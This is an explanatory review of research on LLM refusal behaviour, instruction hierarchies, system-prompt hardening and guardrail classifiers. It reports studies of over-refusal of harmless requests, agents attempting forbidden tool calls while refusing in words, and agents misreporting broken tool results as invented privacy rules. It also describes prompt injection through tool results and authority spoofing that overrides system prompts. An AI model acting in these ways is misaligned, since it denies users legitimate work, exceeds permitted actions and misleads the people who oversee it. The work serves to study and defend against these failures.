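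### Judging the answer instead of the request

Yuan and colleagues attribute the problem to the training target. Refusal training rewards a model for sorting requests by apparent intent, which the model has to infer largely from wording. This works badly for dual-use requests, which can serve legitimate or harmful purposes, because a general answer is often safe when a detailed one isn't. Their method, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, bases training on the safety of the reply instead.

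During fine-tuning, the model learns to choose among a full answer, a limited answer that stays general, and a refusal with an explanation and safer alternatives. During reinforcement learning, two scores between 0 and 1 determine the reward:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Because the helpfulness and safety scores are multiplied, a seriously unsafe reply, which scores 0 for safety, gets no reward however helpful it is. Suppose a flat refusal and a general answer are both fully safe, and score 0.1 and 0.6 for helpfulness. The general answer then gets six times the reward. Adding the scores would work less well, since a perfectly helpful but dangerous reply would get 1, only just less than the refusal's 1.1. Even with multiplication, greater helpfulness can outweigh a slight violation. An answer that scores 1 for helpfulness and 0.9 for safety would get 0.9, more than the general answer's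 0.6.

OpenAI's models used to refuse if the user seemed to be seeking advice or instructions for wrongdoing. Under the new policy, the decision depends on whether the reply would materially lower the barrier to harm.

This method addresses dependence on wording more directly than the others, because two requests for the same information should have the same limits on a safe reply. Some dependence remains, because the new policy still calls for refusal when a user states a clear intention to do harm, even if the information would otherwise be acceptable, and because the models that compute the reward receive the prompt as well as the reply. An agent also has fewer ways to comply partially when its output is an action. If the task is to email a file, for example, it can't send a safe summary instead.

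Yuan and colleagues tested the method in a controlled experiment by training two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini that differed only in the kind of safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many respects. They used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, with four replies per prompt, and a reasoning model judged the replies.

In the controlled experiment, the new training made replies to dual-use prompts safer and left safety about the same for clearly benign and clearly malicious prompts, apart from a small decline on malicious prompts about illicit behavior. Safe replies to malicious prompts became over one point more helpful on a four-point scale, because the model gave explanations and alternatives instead of flat refusals. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones.

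In a controlled comparison of the new training with refusal training, human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, judged replies to 2,000 prompts about illicit behavior. They rated 90% of replies safe under the new training and 87% under refusal training. They found the new model's reply more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's in 30%. The new training therefore brought a modest gain in safety and a large one in helpfulness.

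The remaining failures also tended to be milder. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, judges classed 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe replies as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. An attacker gains less from a deceptive wording if the reply is vague. But the tests used different requests with different apparent intents rather than many wordings of each request, so they are only indirect evidence that decisions became steadier.

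*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes this work as part of a wider shift in research from bare refusals, which it calls shallow and brittle, to safe replies that explain and offer alternatives.

### Principles that come with reasons

*Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026, is far longer than the 2022 list. In it, Anthropic says it generally prefers good values and judgment to strict rules, and it tries to explain the rules it keeps. It wants its model Claude to understand a situation well enough to work out the rules itself, and to find the best action when a rule doesn't anticipate the case. Unfamiliar wording is one such case, so explaining the rules might also help a model handle it, although Anthropic's aim is much broader.

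OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the company's formal framework for model behavior. When OpenAI introduced an earlier version in *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, it said it intended the document to cover every reason its models should refuse. In the October 2026 update, OpenAI moved away from detailed instructions and reorganized the document around five values, including harm minimization and faithfulness to human intent, while keeping firm boundaries. It argued that more capable models need judgment in situations the instructions don't cover, and said it was exploring ways to teach models why the principles matter.

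Relying on judgment makes a model harder to predict, since its response can depend on circumstances a user has invented, such as a false claim about an audit. To learn whether explained principles make refusals more consistent, a developer would have to train two models that differ only in that respect and test both on many wordings of the same requests. The constitution and the Model Spec describe intended behavior, so they aren't enough on their own to settle the question.

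### Why wording still matters

These methods all train on a sample of phrasings. The RLHF objective is an average over the training inputs and sets no requirement for the model's behavior on other inputs. The response to a new phrasing depends on how the reward model and the model trained with it generalize.

Developers also reward helpfulness in the same training. Bai and colleagues found a tension between helpfulness and harmlessness. Models trained for helpfulness are more willing to obey harmful requests, while models trained for harmlessness tend to be evasive. The formula shows how rewarding both makes refusals sensitive to wording. Suppose, with even starting odds, that complying earns 2β for helpfulness and refusing earns 8β for avoiding obvious harm. The gap is 6β, as before. Now suppose the same task, with the same consequences, is worded in an unfamiliar way that makes the harm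 harder for the reward model to detect. If refusing then earns only 3β, the gap falls to 1β and the refusal rate to 73%. If the reward model detects no harm at all, the reward for helpfulness puts complying ahead by 2β, and the model refuses only 12% of the time.

The form of the refusals in the training data also matters. Many open with a stock apology and refusal, then give a reason. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, tested whether this template teaches models to refuse prompts because they contain alarming words. They fine-tuned four pretrained models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests, varying only the form of the refusals. They then measured how often the models complied with two sets of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones and two sets of harmful prompts. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B.

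| Form of refusal in training | Harmless: XSTest-Safe | Harmless: OKTest | Harmful: AdvBench | Harmful: MaliciousInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock sentence and reason | 39% | 41% | 2% | 2% |
| Stock sentence only | 48% | 44% | 3% | 2% |
| Neutral opening and reason | 44% | 46% | 2% | 4% |
| Varied refusal sentence and reason | 55% | 55% | 2% | 2% |
| Reason only | 71% | 60% | 2% | 6% |
| Reason that names the requested action | 80% | 72% | 4% | 5% |

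Removing the stock sentence raised compliance with harmless prompts by 32 points on one test and 19 on the other. It also reduced safety slightly, raising compliance on MaliciousInstruct from 2% to 6%. Mistral 7B showed the same pattern, with compliance on MaliciousInstruct rising from 0% to 6%.

Models trained with the neutral control opening, which only thanked the user for asking, refused almost as many harmless prompts as those trained with the stock refusal. Much of the problem therefore comes from starting every reply to a harmful request the same way, regardless of the opening's meaning. Using 15 different refusal sentences reduced these refusals, but less than leaving the sentences out.

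Cutting the reason to one sentence left the benefit in place, so reply length doesn't explain the difference. Small model size doesn't explain it either, because Llama 3.1 70B complied with 50% of the XSTest-Safe prompts when trained with the stock sentence and reason, and 75% when trained with the reason alone. Increasing the number of harmful examples from 256 to 1,024 lowered the 8B model's compliance on that test from 48% to 24% when it was trained on stock sentences alone, but the model trained on reasons alone stayed at 71%.

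In another experiment, Kim and Kim added the refusal sentence only to training examples containing one chosen word, such as "steal" or "shoot", which was about 51 of the 256 examples. Compliance with harmless prompts containing "shoot" fell from 88% to 72% when that was the chosen word, and stayed at 88% or above when it was another word. The evidence for "money" is weaker, because compliance fell from 60% to 36% when "money" was the chosen word but also fell to 42% when any other word was chosen. Each word was tested on 50 prompts, so the difference between 36% and 42% is three prompts.

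The effect also shows in the first token of the reply. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. On harmful prompts, the average entropy of the first token was 0.04 after training with the stock sentence, which means the model typically put nearly all its probability on one token. After training with reasons only, it was 1.11. Kim and Kim also examined which words in XSTest-Safe prompts influenced the model most. After training with the stock sentence, these were isolated risky words in 61% of prompts and meaningful parts of the request in 9%. After training with reasons only, they were meaningful parts in 99%.

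These models had far less safety training than commercial ones. Meta's instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B complied with 85% of the XSTest-Safe prompts, so a full training process can evidently avoid much of the problem. The experiment explains false refusals better than missed harm. On four sets of prompts that test whether adversarial phrasing gets past refusals, average harmful compliance was nearly the same with reasons only (20%) as with the template (21%).

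### Refusal inside the model

Researchers can also look for refusal in a model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes at each token. They take the difference between the average activations for prompts the model should decline and the average for harmless prompts. This difference is a direction in a space with thousands of dimensions. An influential paper by Arditi and colleagues (2024) argued that a single direction accounts for refusal.

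In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 categories of prompts. Some involve harm, such as hate speech or help with crimes, while others leave out necessary information or ask for something the model can't do. If refusal had one direction, all 11 would have cosine similarities close to 1. In Gemma 2 9B, the similarity was typically between 0.4 and 0.6 (angles of roughly 53 to 66 degrees), and several pairs were almost at right angles. Directions for harmful requests resembled one another more than they resembled those for impossible or incomplete requests.

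The directions still have much in common. Using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into simpler features, Joad and colleagues found a small core of features that recur across the categories. A larger set of features is specific to particular topics or styles of refusal, such as legal disclaimers or short expressions of confusion. This suggests that refusal has a shared core with several variants, at least in the 7-to-9-billion-parameter models they studied. The categories differ in topic as well as in the reason for refusing, so the geometry of the directions alone can't show that each reason has its own mechanism.

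Activations depend on all the preceding text, so different wordings of a request can put the model in different internal states before it replies. Training has to make refusal likely from each of those states. Xu, Wang and Zhu (2026) found in *Question, Then Affirm* that equivalent statements can leave the model in different internal states and get different decisions.

### Personas, paraphrases and false refusals

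Wording also changes how often models refuse harmless requests. Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured this in *No for Some, Yes for Others* for 16 open-weight models on three tasks. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, how polite a text is, or how offensive it is. Most prompts asked how one of 15 kinds of people, described by gender, race, religion or disability, would answer. Each prompt had nine versions, which combined three phrasings with three levels of strictness about the form of the answer. Because testing every combination would have been too expensive, the researchers drew a balanced random sample of 30,000 to 50,000 prompts per task.

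Models refused 1.4% of the prompts about logic, 5.6% of those about politeness and 14.7% of those about offensiveness. The model affected the refusal rate most, followed by the task, the persona and the version of the prompt. On the offensiveness task, Llama 2 13B refused 87% of prompts, Llama 3 8B 23% and Llama 3.2 3B 0.1%. The newer Llama models refused less, but Gemma 2 9B refused 13%, more than the older Gemma 7B, which refused 0.2%.

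Averaged over models and over the politeness and offensiveness tasks, refusal rates ranged from 4.2% when models were asked how an able-bodied person would judge a text to 14.7% when they were asked how a Black person would. This difference is troubling, but it isn't purely an effect of framing, because the prompts ask slightly different questions.

Prompt wording ranks low overall, but it has large effects in particular models. Gemma 2 9B refused 39.65% of the offensiveness prompts that allowed a free-form answer, compared with 13.18% of all offensiveness prompts. Since each level of strictness made up about a third of the prompts, nearly all of its refusals must have come from the free-form versions. The same is true of Qwen 1.5 32B. Scoring may explain part of this, because Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues counted any reply beginning with "no," as a refusal, and a free-form prompt leaves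 more room for such a reply.

### When stating a legal role backfires

In *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*, Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026) found that small models refused harmless requests more often when told that the user worked in law. A true statement about the user's job should, if anything, make a legitimate request easier to grant. The models were of a size that a law office or court might run on its own computers to keep files confidential. The researchers gave four models, at temperature 0, 1,000 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, 200 each on violence, sex, harm, illegal acts and unethical behavior. Each prompt appeared either alone or after a sentence presenting the user as a defense lawyer or as legal counsel at a national supreme court. For French and German, they translated the prompts by machine and tested only the supreme court role.

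| Model | English: no role | English: lawyer | English: court | French: no role → court | German: no role → court |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.3% | 11.1% | 13.2% | 16.8% → 46.9% | 16.5% → 53.3% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 10.7% | 15.2% | 21.8% | 6.3% → 12.7% | 4.0% → 7.4% |
| Apertus 8B | 5.6% | 14.3% | 12.2% | 1.4% → 25.1% | 1.9% → 3.5% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 2.2% | 3.8% | 2.6% | 0.0% → 0.2% | 0.0% → 0.3% |

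Kucherenko and colleagues summarize the increase as a factor of 2 to 20. In English, it was below this range in several cases, with factors between 1.4 and 2.6 for the three models that reacted clearly. Apertus in French had the largest increase, a factor of about 18. Qwen 3 hardly ever refused in any language.

Gemma did not refuse any more often when a standard attempt to override the model's restrictions replaced the role before the request. For Gemma, this is evidence against the idea that the role matters only because it adds text there. A neutral sentence of similar length would have been a cleaner control.

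They also reworded the role statements and repeated the English test on the prompts about sex. Refusals stayed well above the level without a role, so the claim itself seems to matter, but its phrasing also had an effect. Apertus refused 34 of 200 prompts with the original lawyer sentence and 57 with the paraphrase. For the court, it refused 29 with the original and 55 with the paraphrase.

Results were mixed when the models had to extract key information from 1,652 paragraphs of real Swiss criminal judgments. With the supreme court role, Llama's refusals rose from 18.8% to 69.0% in English but only from 25.6% to 28.5% in German. Apertus's rose from 1.1% to 19.3% in French. Gemma, which had reacted to the role on the artificial prompts, refused almost nothing with or without it. A court therefore could not have predicted from the artificial prompts whether refusals would disrupt its own work.

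Kucherenko and colleagues cite a similar result in cybersecurity, where Campbell and colleagues (2026) found that explicit authorization increased refusals. In contrast, Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.1 found that the model accepted unverifiable authorization too readily. Mentioning the auditor in the office example could therefore lead one model to send the customer file and another to refuse.

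## Safety instructions in the system prompt

An operator usually can't retrain a commercial model but can write rules for it. In the office example, the operator might add a sentence to the system prompt telling the agent never to email customer data outside the firm, even if the user says the recipient is an auditor. The sentence takes effect at once and leaves the model's weights unchanged. It changes the probability of the forbidden email call from P(call | request) to P(call | rule, request). A good rule makes this probability much smaller but not zero, because nothing outside the model enforces the rule.

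### How a rule competes with other text

Earlier text influences the next token largely through attention heads, which are components that collect information from the tokens so far. A head's output is

*o* = α₁*v*₁ + α₂*v*₂ + … + α*ₜ*v*ₜ*

where each *v* is a list of numbers computed from one token, and the weights α are positive and add up to 1. The rule's tokens share that total with the user's request, the documents the agent has opened and everything else in the context.

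In *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave three open-weight models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, conflicting system and user messages, such as one asking for an answer in English and the other for an answer in French. The models followed the system message only 4% to 18% of the time. The researchers then looked for attention heads in which the user's message had more influence than the system message on the first token of the reply. In those heads, they scaled up the value vectors (*v*) of the system message's tokens and scaled down those of the user's. The models then followed the system message 70% to 92% of the time, with the weights and prompts unchanged. The system message had evidently reached those heads but had been outweighed there by the user's message.

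An operator who reaches a model over the internet can't change its weights and has to rely on the wording of the prompt. Zeng and colleagues added a sentence telling the model to always follow the constraint. Llama 3.1 70B's obedience rose from about 5% to between 25% and 32%, while Qwen 2.5 7B's stayed at 12% or below.

Another test put both demands in the user's message and attributed one to a chief executive and the other to an intern. The same models followed the chief executive's demand 34% to 61% of the time. The two tests used different templates, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is large. Attributing a demand to a chief executive in the user's message seems to have influenced the models more than putting it in the system prompt. That is a problem for an office agent, because any employee can type that the chief executive has approved an email. The models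 date from 2024, and developers have since put much more work into this problem.

### Forms of hardening

Prompt hardening means writing rules so that other text is less likely to override them. The simplest form is an explicit prohibition, which names the forbidden action instead of asking the model to be careful. The operator can also tell the model to ignore attempts to override the prohibition, or prescribe the exact words of a refusal. A reminder repeats the rule after the user's text, so that it is among the last things in the context when the model starts its reply. The operator can also state whose instructions take priority in a conflict, and can mark outside text as data by telling the model that web pages, files and other tool results are untrusted and that instructions inside them have no authority.

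How much any of this helps depends on how much weight the model has learned to give the operator's text.

### Training an order of priority

In 2024, Wallace and colleagues proposed the instruction hierarchy, in which a model is trained to prioritize some sources of text in its context over others. OpenAI's current order starts with system messages, which come from the model's provider, followed by developer messages from whoever builds the application, then user messages, then tool results. An operator's rules would normally be developer messages.

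Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, write the policy in terms of sets. Let *B*₀ be all possible replies, and let *Cᵢ* be the replies that satisfy the instructions at level *i*, counting from the top. Then

*Bᵢ* = *Bᵢ*₋₁ ∩ *Cᵢ* if at least one reply is in both sets, and *Bᵢ* = *Bᵢ*₋₁ otherwise

The model should follow a user's instructions only when they are compatible with the operator's. Suppose the operator forbids sending customer data outside the firm, and an employee asks the model to email the customer file to an outside address. The model can't follow both instructions, so it should follow the operator's. If the employee only asks for a bulleted list, the model can follow both.

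The formula resolves conflicts that the model has detected, but it doesn't determine whether an auditor is an outsider. It is also rather permissive about instructions in tool results. If a supplier's document contains an instruction to write summaries in capital letters, the formula implies that the agent should follow it, because the instruction doesn't conflict with anything the employee or the operator asked for.

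Guo's team at OpenAI released its training data in March 2026. Each task has a privileged instruction and a blank for a conflicting one. The privileged instructions are deliberately easy, such as using a certain word, writing valid JSON (a common data format) or keeping a PIN secret, so that a failure reflects the wrong priority and not a lack of ability. A short Python program checks each reply instead of a language model, because a model in training can learn to exploit a grader's mistakes. During training, another model fills in the blank with a message aimed at the current version of the model, so the conflicts get harder as the model improves. Reinforcement learning then makes passing replies more likely.

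After this training, GPT-5-Mini's average score for following the higher-priority instruction rose from 84.1% to 94.1% across 16 benchmarks. Its rate of unsafe behavior on sensitive conversations also fell, from 6.6% to 0.7%, when the system prompt contained a written safety policy. The drop in unsafe behavior is the more interesting result because the training tasks were mostly simple ones about wording, format and secrecy. Guo and colleagues suggest that once a safety policy is in the system prompt, a harmful request is another low-priority instruction that conflicts with a higher-priority one.

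A model can also do well on such tasks by refusing whenever a message mentions a password. One of the four groups of tasks therefore consists of harmless requests that look forbidden, and a refusal counts as a failure. When the researchers left that group out, the model scored slightly higher on obeying privileged instructions (95.7%) and on safety (97.4%, up from 95.7%). But its score for avoiding needless refusals fell from 95.0% to 83.1%, and its helpfulness on the safety test fell from 77.3% to 61.3%.

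Even the full training made GPT-5-Mini do somewhat worse in chat comparisons. It beat the older model o1 in 71% of them before the training and 66% after, though its science and mathematics scores held steady. Its score on conflicts between system and developer messages stayed at 86%. The researchers also hired 127 people to attack the models and let them refine their attacks as they went. The attackers succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the trained one, even though they made more attempts per task against the trained one (52 on average, compared with 33).

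Training also made reminders less useful. Repeating the privileged instruction after the conflicting text made the original GPT-5-Mini more robust, with a slight loss of ability. For the trained version, Guo and colleagues found that such measures brought small gains in robustness with a larger loss of ability, and some made the model both less robust and less able.

### What stricter wording gains

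*IH-BENCHMARK* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflicts, five times each. All three researchers work at HiddenLayer, which sells AI security. In 499 of the conflicts, the user asked for something that the system prompt ruled out. In the other 1,824, a tool result contained an instruction that the user hadn't given. Models kept to the higher-priority requirement 84.6% of the time on average in the first group and 69.6% in the second. Grok 4.20 scored 92.7% and 61.2%, so a model that usually follows the system prompt over the user may still often fail when the conflicting instruction is in a tool result.

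Part of that gap may come from a stricter standard. McCauley and colleagues hold that an agent should never follow instructions in tool results, so an agent that obeys a planted request to write in capital letters fails, though the formula above would allow it. Models did worst on planted instructions like this one, about format and language, which they resisted only 49.8% of the time, compared with 80.3% for attempts to make them disclose information. The average of 69.6% is therefore a poor guide to how often an agent would leak a customer file.

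The benchmark also varied the warning in the system prompt. The table shows how often some of the models resisted instructions planted in tool results.

| Model | No warning | Brief warning | Detailed warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 93.7% | 98.4% | 99.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 81.4% | 90.8% | 95.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.4% | 92.8% | 98.5% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 31.6% | 31.1% | 35.2% |
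| Grok 4.20 | 31.0% | 63.7% | 88.9% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 5.4% | 5.1% | 5.5% |
| Average of all 32 | 63.4% | 69.3% | 76.2% |

Grok 4.20 and Nova 2 Lite started with nearly the same score, but the same warning nearly tripled one score and barely changed the other, so an operator can't predict how much the warning will help from a model's score without it. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also improved, which shows that added text can help fairly strong models and that the result for the retrained GPT-5-Mini doesn't hold for every model.

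When the user's message conflicted with the system prompt, stronger wording helped up to a point. Models followed a plainly stated rule 78.3% of the time on average, and adding clauses against attempts to override it raised that to 93.2%. When the prompt also prescribed the words of the refusal, the average score fell to 85.0%, and DeepSeek V3.1 dropped from 88.6% to 41.1%. The test required both obedience to the rule and the prescribed refusal, so a model could fail it without breaking the rule. The drop suggests a risk in giving a model two things to get right at once, but it doesn't show that models broke the original rule more often.

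Models followed narrow rules more often than broad ones. They obeyed a ban on one tool 89.5% of the time and limits on a tool's parameters 91.5% of the time, but a ban on all tools only 53.2% of the time. For the office agent, this suggests that a rule about permitted recipients would work better than a general instruction not to use the tools.

Models also resisted planted instructions more often when the user's harmless request described the desired result (71.6%) than when it named the tool to use (67.7%). For MiniMax M2.5, the rates were 63.2% and 51.2%. Average resistance varied more with how the planted text was presented, from 64.0% to 75.4%. A detailed warning in the system prompt roughly halved that spread.

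### Rules that lose force with distance

The system prompt is at the start of the context, so it gets further from the model's next token as a session goes on. In *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, Kariyappa and Suh (2026) told Gemma 4 31B in the system prompt to answer only in English, added some unrelated chat, and then had the user ask for a reply in French. The model kept to English 61.7% of the time after one unrelated exchange, but never after eight. Yet when asked directly whether the request conflicted with its instructions, the model was almost always right, even in the longer conversations, so it could still recognize the conflict when it didn't follow the rule.

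The models' written reasoning showed three ways they failed to follow a rule. In some cases the reasoning left out the rule, in others it mentioned the rule but gave priority to the wrong instruction, and in others it reached the right decision but the reply didn't follow it. On rules about format and wording, Qwen 3.6 mostly prioritized the wrong instruction when the conflicting messages were close together, and increasingly missed the rule as they moved apart. On safety rules, Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed mainly by giving replies that departed from its reasoning. In one case, a model's reasoning noted that the reply must not contain a secret code, but the reply contained it anyway. A reminder might help when a model misses a rule, but it seems unlikely to help when the model has already cited the rule correctly.

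Gemma followed nearly all the safety rules at every length Kariyappa and Suh tested, so its collapse on the language rule doesn't imply that distance also weakens rules about harm.

In *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the rule comes from the user, early in the conversation. For example, a user asks an agent to clean up an inbox but to get approval before deleting anything. The agent complies, the conversation moves on, and later the user asks it to continue with the inbox. The researchers built 103 cases like this and varied the length of the conversation and whether the user repeated the rule. The table shows how often GPT-5.5 finished the task but broke the rule.

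| | User repeats the rule | Rule appears only earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Short conversation | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Long conversation | 1.0% | 12.4% |

The agent had trouble only when the conversation was long and the rule was not repeated. This happened even though nobody was attacking the agent and the long conversations contained only about 6,000 tokens, which is little for a current model. In 11.5% of matched pairs, GPT-5.5 did the task safely when the rule was repeated and unsafely when it was not. For the other six models, the figure ranged from 6.8% to 27.8%.

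The worst of them, Qwen 3.5 4B, broke the rule in 31.1% of runs. A general reminder lowered that to 28.0%, which is within the variation between repeated runs. When Shen and colleagues instead used a language model to find the relevant rule and restate it as the task resumed, the rate fell to 4.3%. The improvement came from having the particular rule close to the decision. The finding applies to system prompts only by analogy, but it suggests that repeating the rule about customer data whenever the agent is about to send email would work better than writing a longer system prompt.

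### Safe words and unsafe calls

A safety rule in an agent's system prompt has to change the agent's tool calls as well as its replies. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) ran six models as agents in six fields, including law, finance and pharmaceuticals. Each agent had four or five simulated tools. In each field, it received seven requests for protected data, five of which used known ways of getting past refusals.

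Cartagena and Teixeira ran every request with a neutral system prompt and with two versions that added a final paragraph to it. The safety-reinforced version told the agent to check that an action was authorized before calling a tool, to leave sensitive personal data alone unless it had explicit permission, and to explain a refusal instead of going ahead with tool calls. The tool-encouraging version told it to call all relevant tools first, without waiting to be asked. Over two days in February 2026, they collected 17,420 usable data points, 3,887 of them from legitimate requests that served as controls.

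Ordinary code marked a run as safe if the agent attempted no forbidden call. The last column of the table shows how many times higher the odds of a safe run were with the safety-reinforced prompt than with the neutral one. These ratios are calculated from the rounded percentages.

| Model | Neutral | Safety-reinforced | Tool-encouraging | Range in points | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
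| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 74% | 21 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 16% | 57 | 6.0 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 57% | 24% | 33 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 50% | 29 | 2.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 64% | 25% | 39 | 4.1 |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 60% | 15% | 45 | 5.0 |

Safe tool use varied with the prompt by 21 to 57 percentage points, depending on the model. Claude's range was narrow partly because 80% of its runs were already safe without the safety paragraph, which left little room for improvement. Adding the paragraph still multiplied Claude's odds of a safe run by nearly five, about as much as GLM's. This suggests a different reading from that of Cartagena and Teixeira, who take the narrow range as a sign that Claude's safety comes mainly from training.

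Claude's safety rate was already high with the neutral prompt because it made no tool calls in 74% of runs, and a run without tool calls automatically counts as safe. Among runs with at least one call, all six models were safe only 11% to 24% of the time. Avoiding tools also explains most of DeepSeek's odd result. Its average number of calls fell from 3.4 to 1.8 per run when the prompt urged it to use tools, and nobody has established why. The control requests tested whether agents made forbidden calls while doing legitimate work, but not how much of that work they finished, so a system-prompt paragraph that only made agents reluctant to act would have scored well.

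The three paragraphs also contain different instructions, each with only one wording, so the ranges show the effect of changing the operator's instructions but not the effect of rephrasing them. The nearest test of framing was in the user requests, half of which named the tool while the other half only described the goal. This made no significant difference for five of the models, but GPT-5.2 was about 10 points less safe when the request named the tool. The roughly 750 runs behind each percentage come from only 84 different requests, though most of the differences between prompts remained significant when the researchers kept one run per setup.

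In 219 runs with the safety-reinforced prompt, about 5% of the total, the agent refused in words but had attempted the forbidden call. All six models did this at least once, and nearly half of the cases were in law. The proportion was far higher when the prompt encouraged tool use. Under that prompt, GPT-5.2 refused in words in 266 runs and attempted a forbidden call in 211 of them.

Some of these agents may have looked up the data, seen what it was and then declined to pass it on. The scoring used the final reply, which comes after the tool calls, and counted it as a refusal only if it disclosed none of the planted personal details. Refusing at that point does some good when the call only reads data, but none when the call sends an email, because the email has already gone out.

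Cartagena and Teixeira also maintain Edictum, an open-source library that enforces rules on tool calls, and they used it in the experiment. They therefore have an interest in finding that models need outside enforcement, although they have published their data and code. When Edictum blocked forbidden calls, leaks of personal data under the neutral prompt fell by 6 to 31 points, but the agents attempted such calls about as often as before.

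### Smaller and uneven gains

Adding safety instructions to the system prompt had much less effect in *Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026). It raised Gemini 3 Pro's score by 0.3 points and Claude Opus 4.5's by 0.4, and lowered GPT-5.2 Pro's by 0.3. Each of these changes amounts to about two of the test's 580 scenarios. DeepSeek V3.2 gained more, at 5.5 points.

The two results are compatible because the benchmarks measure different things. Naik and colleagues score whether an agent makes the right tool calls in the right order and reports the results accurately. More than two-thirds of their scenarios are ordinary tasks in which nothing goes wrong. The stronger models failed mainly by omitting necessary calls, and telling an agent to be careful is unlikely to fix that. DeepSeek often chose the wrong tool, which guidance about tools can correct.

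Most of the researchers work at Vectara, which sells a platform for agents. They built an alternative that checks each tool call before it runs. It beat the added instructions for every model, gaining 2.8 to 7.7 points. They call it structural, but a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, does the checking, so it is also a learned defense.

*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) compared two short system-prompt passages. One told the agent that it was trusted to work independently within its normal scope. The other told it that actions outside normal operations were strictly prohibited and that it must watch for the risks of its own actions. Twelve models went through 1,072 scenarios with each passage, while a simulated user pressed them to cut corners for up to four turns. Across both passages, a judging model rated 47.1% of the runs unsafe.

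The warning lowered the unsafe rate for most models. The Claude models had little room to improve, and the effect was weak for most models in scenarios about misleading information and long tasks. In one such scenario, a summary states that every inspection for a building permit has passed, but the underlying records show that the fire inspection is still pending. In one run, the agent opened the records, reported finding no discrepancy and approved the permit. A warning against unauthorized actions can do little when the agent has misread the facts that make the action unauthorized.

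The comparison probably overstates what a warning adds to an ordinary prompt, because Jia and colleagues did not test a neutral version. Telling an agent that it is trusted may itself make it bolder, so the difference combines the effects of the warning and the statement of trust. The judgments are also noisy. Human reviewers agreed with the judging model's verdicts 78.1% of the time and with one another 80.0% of the time.

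### Invented policies

Safety wording can also make an agent's explanations less truthful. In *Guardrails as Scapegoats* (Singh, 2026), four models answered routine business requests using tools that had failed and returned an empty or broken result without an error message. An honest agent would report that it had received no usable data. With a neutral system prompt, the agents more often treated the empty result as a real answer, for instance by saying that a customer had no profile. They blamed a nonexistent privacy rule or other policy in only 1 of 396 replies.

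Singh then added an instruction to put privacy and data security first and not to share restricted or confidential information. The number of replies that blamed a policy rose to 15 of 380. That is still only about 4%, and the GPT-4o and Llama 3 models tested are now old, but the increase is too large to be chance. Nine of the fifteen replies concerned medical records. The new instruction makes some reluctance about medical records understandable, but the explanation was false because the tool had returned nothing to withhold. An operator who reads that reply in a log will think the safety rule is working and won't look for the broken tool. An instruction to report empty or broken results might prevent some of these replies because, unlike the privacy instruction, it would address the actual fault.

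## Guardrail classifiers

A rule in the system prompt works only if the agent's model follows it. A guardrail classifier doesn't rely on the model following instructions, but its verdicts depend on its training data and the chosen threshold.

### From a written policy to a score

Developers start by writing a policy on what to block. Anthropic calls its policy a constitution, the term it also used for the principles in Constitutional AI. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives the example of a model that should help with college chemistry homework but not with making Schedule 1 chemicals, which the Chemical Weapons Convention restricts most tightly.

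The developer then needs examples of both allowed and prohibited text. People can label real conversations, or a language model can write examples from the policy, as Anthropic had one do to train its classifiers. The right label is often debatable. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen et al., 2026) combined nine safety datasets under one policy with 15 categories of harm and had three commercial models label all 32,460 samples. The models agreed fully on 20,133 samples. People had to settle the other 38%, where the models disagreed about whether the text was unsafe or which categories it belonged to.

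Most guard models are language models that developers fine-tune to produce a one-word verdict, "safe" or "unsafe", and the probability of "unsafe" serves as the score. Let *s*(*x*) be the score of a text *x*, and let *y* be 1 if its label is harmful and 0 if not. Training typically minimizes the average of

−[*y* log *s*(*x*) + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *s*(*x*))]

For a harmful text, a score of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 and a score of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.3, so confident mistakes produce the largest losses. In deployment, the software blocks *x* if *s*(*x*) is at least some threshold *t*.

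### Choosing the threshold

A classifier can miss harmful text or block harmless text, and the threshold affects both:

miss rate = P(*s*(*x*) < *t* | harmful)

false-refusal rate = P(*s*(*x*) ≥ *t* | harmless)

Raising *t* reduces false refusals at the price of more misses, and lowering it does the reverse. If the scores were accurate probabilities of harm, the best threshold would follow from the costs of the two errors:

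*t* = cost of a false refusal / (cost of a false refusal + cost of a miss)

If a miss were 99 times as bad as a false refusal, the software should block anything with at least a 1% chance of being harmful.

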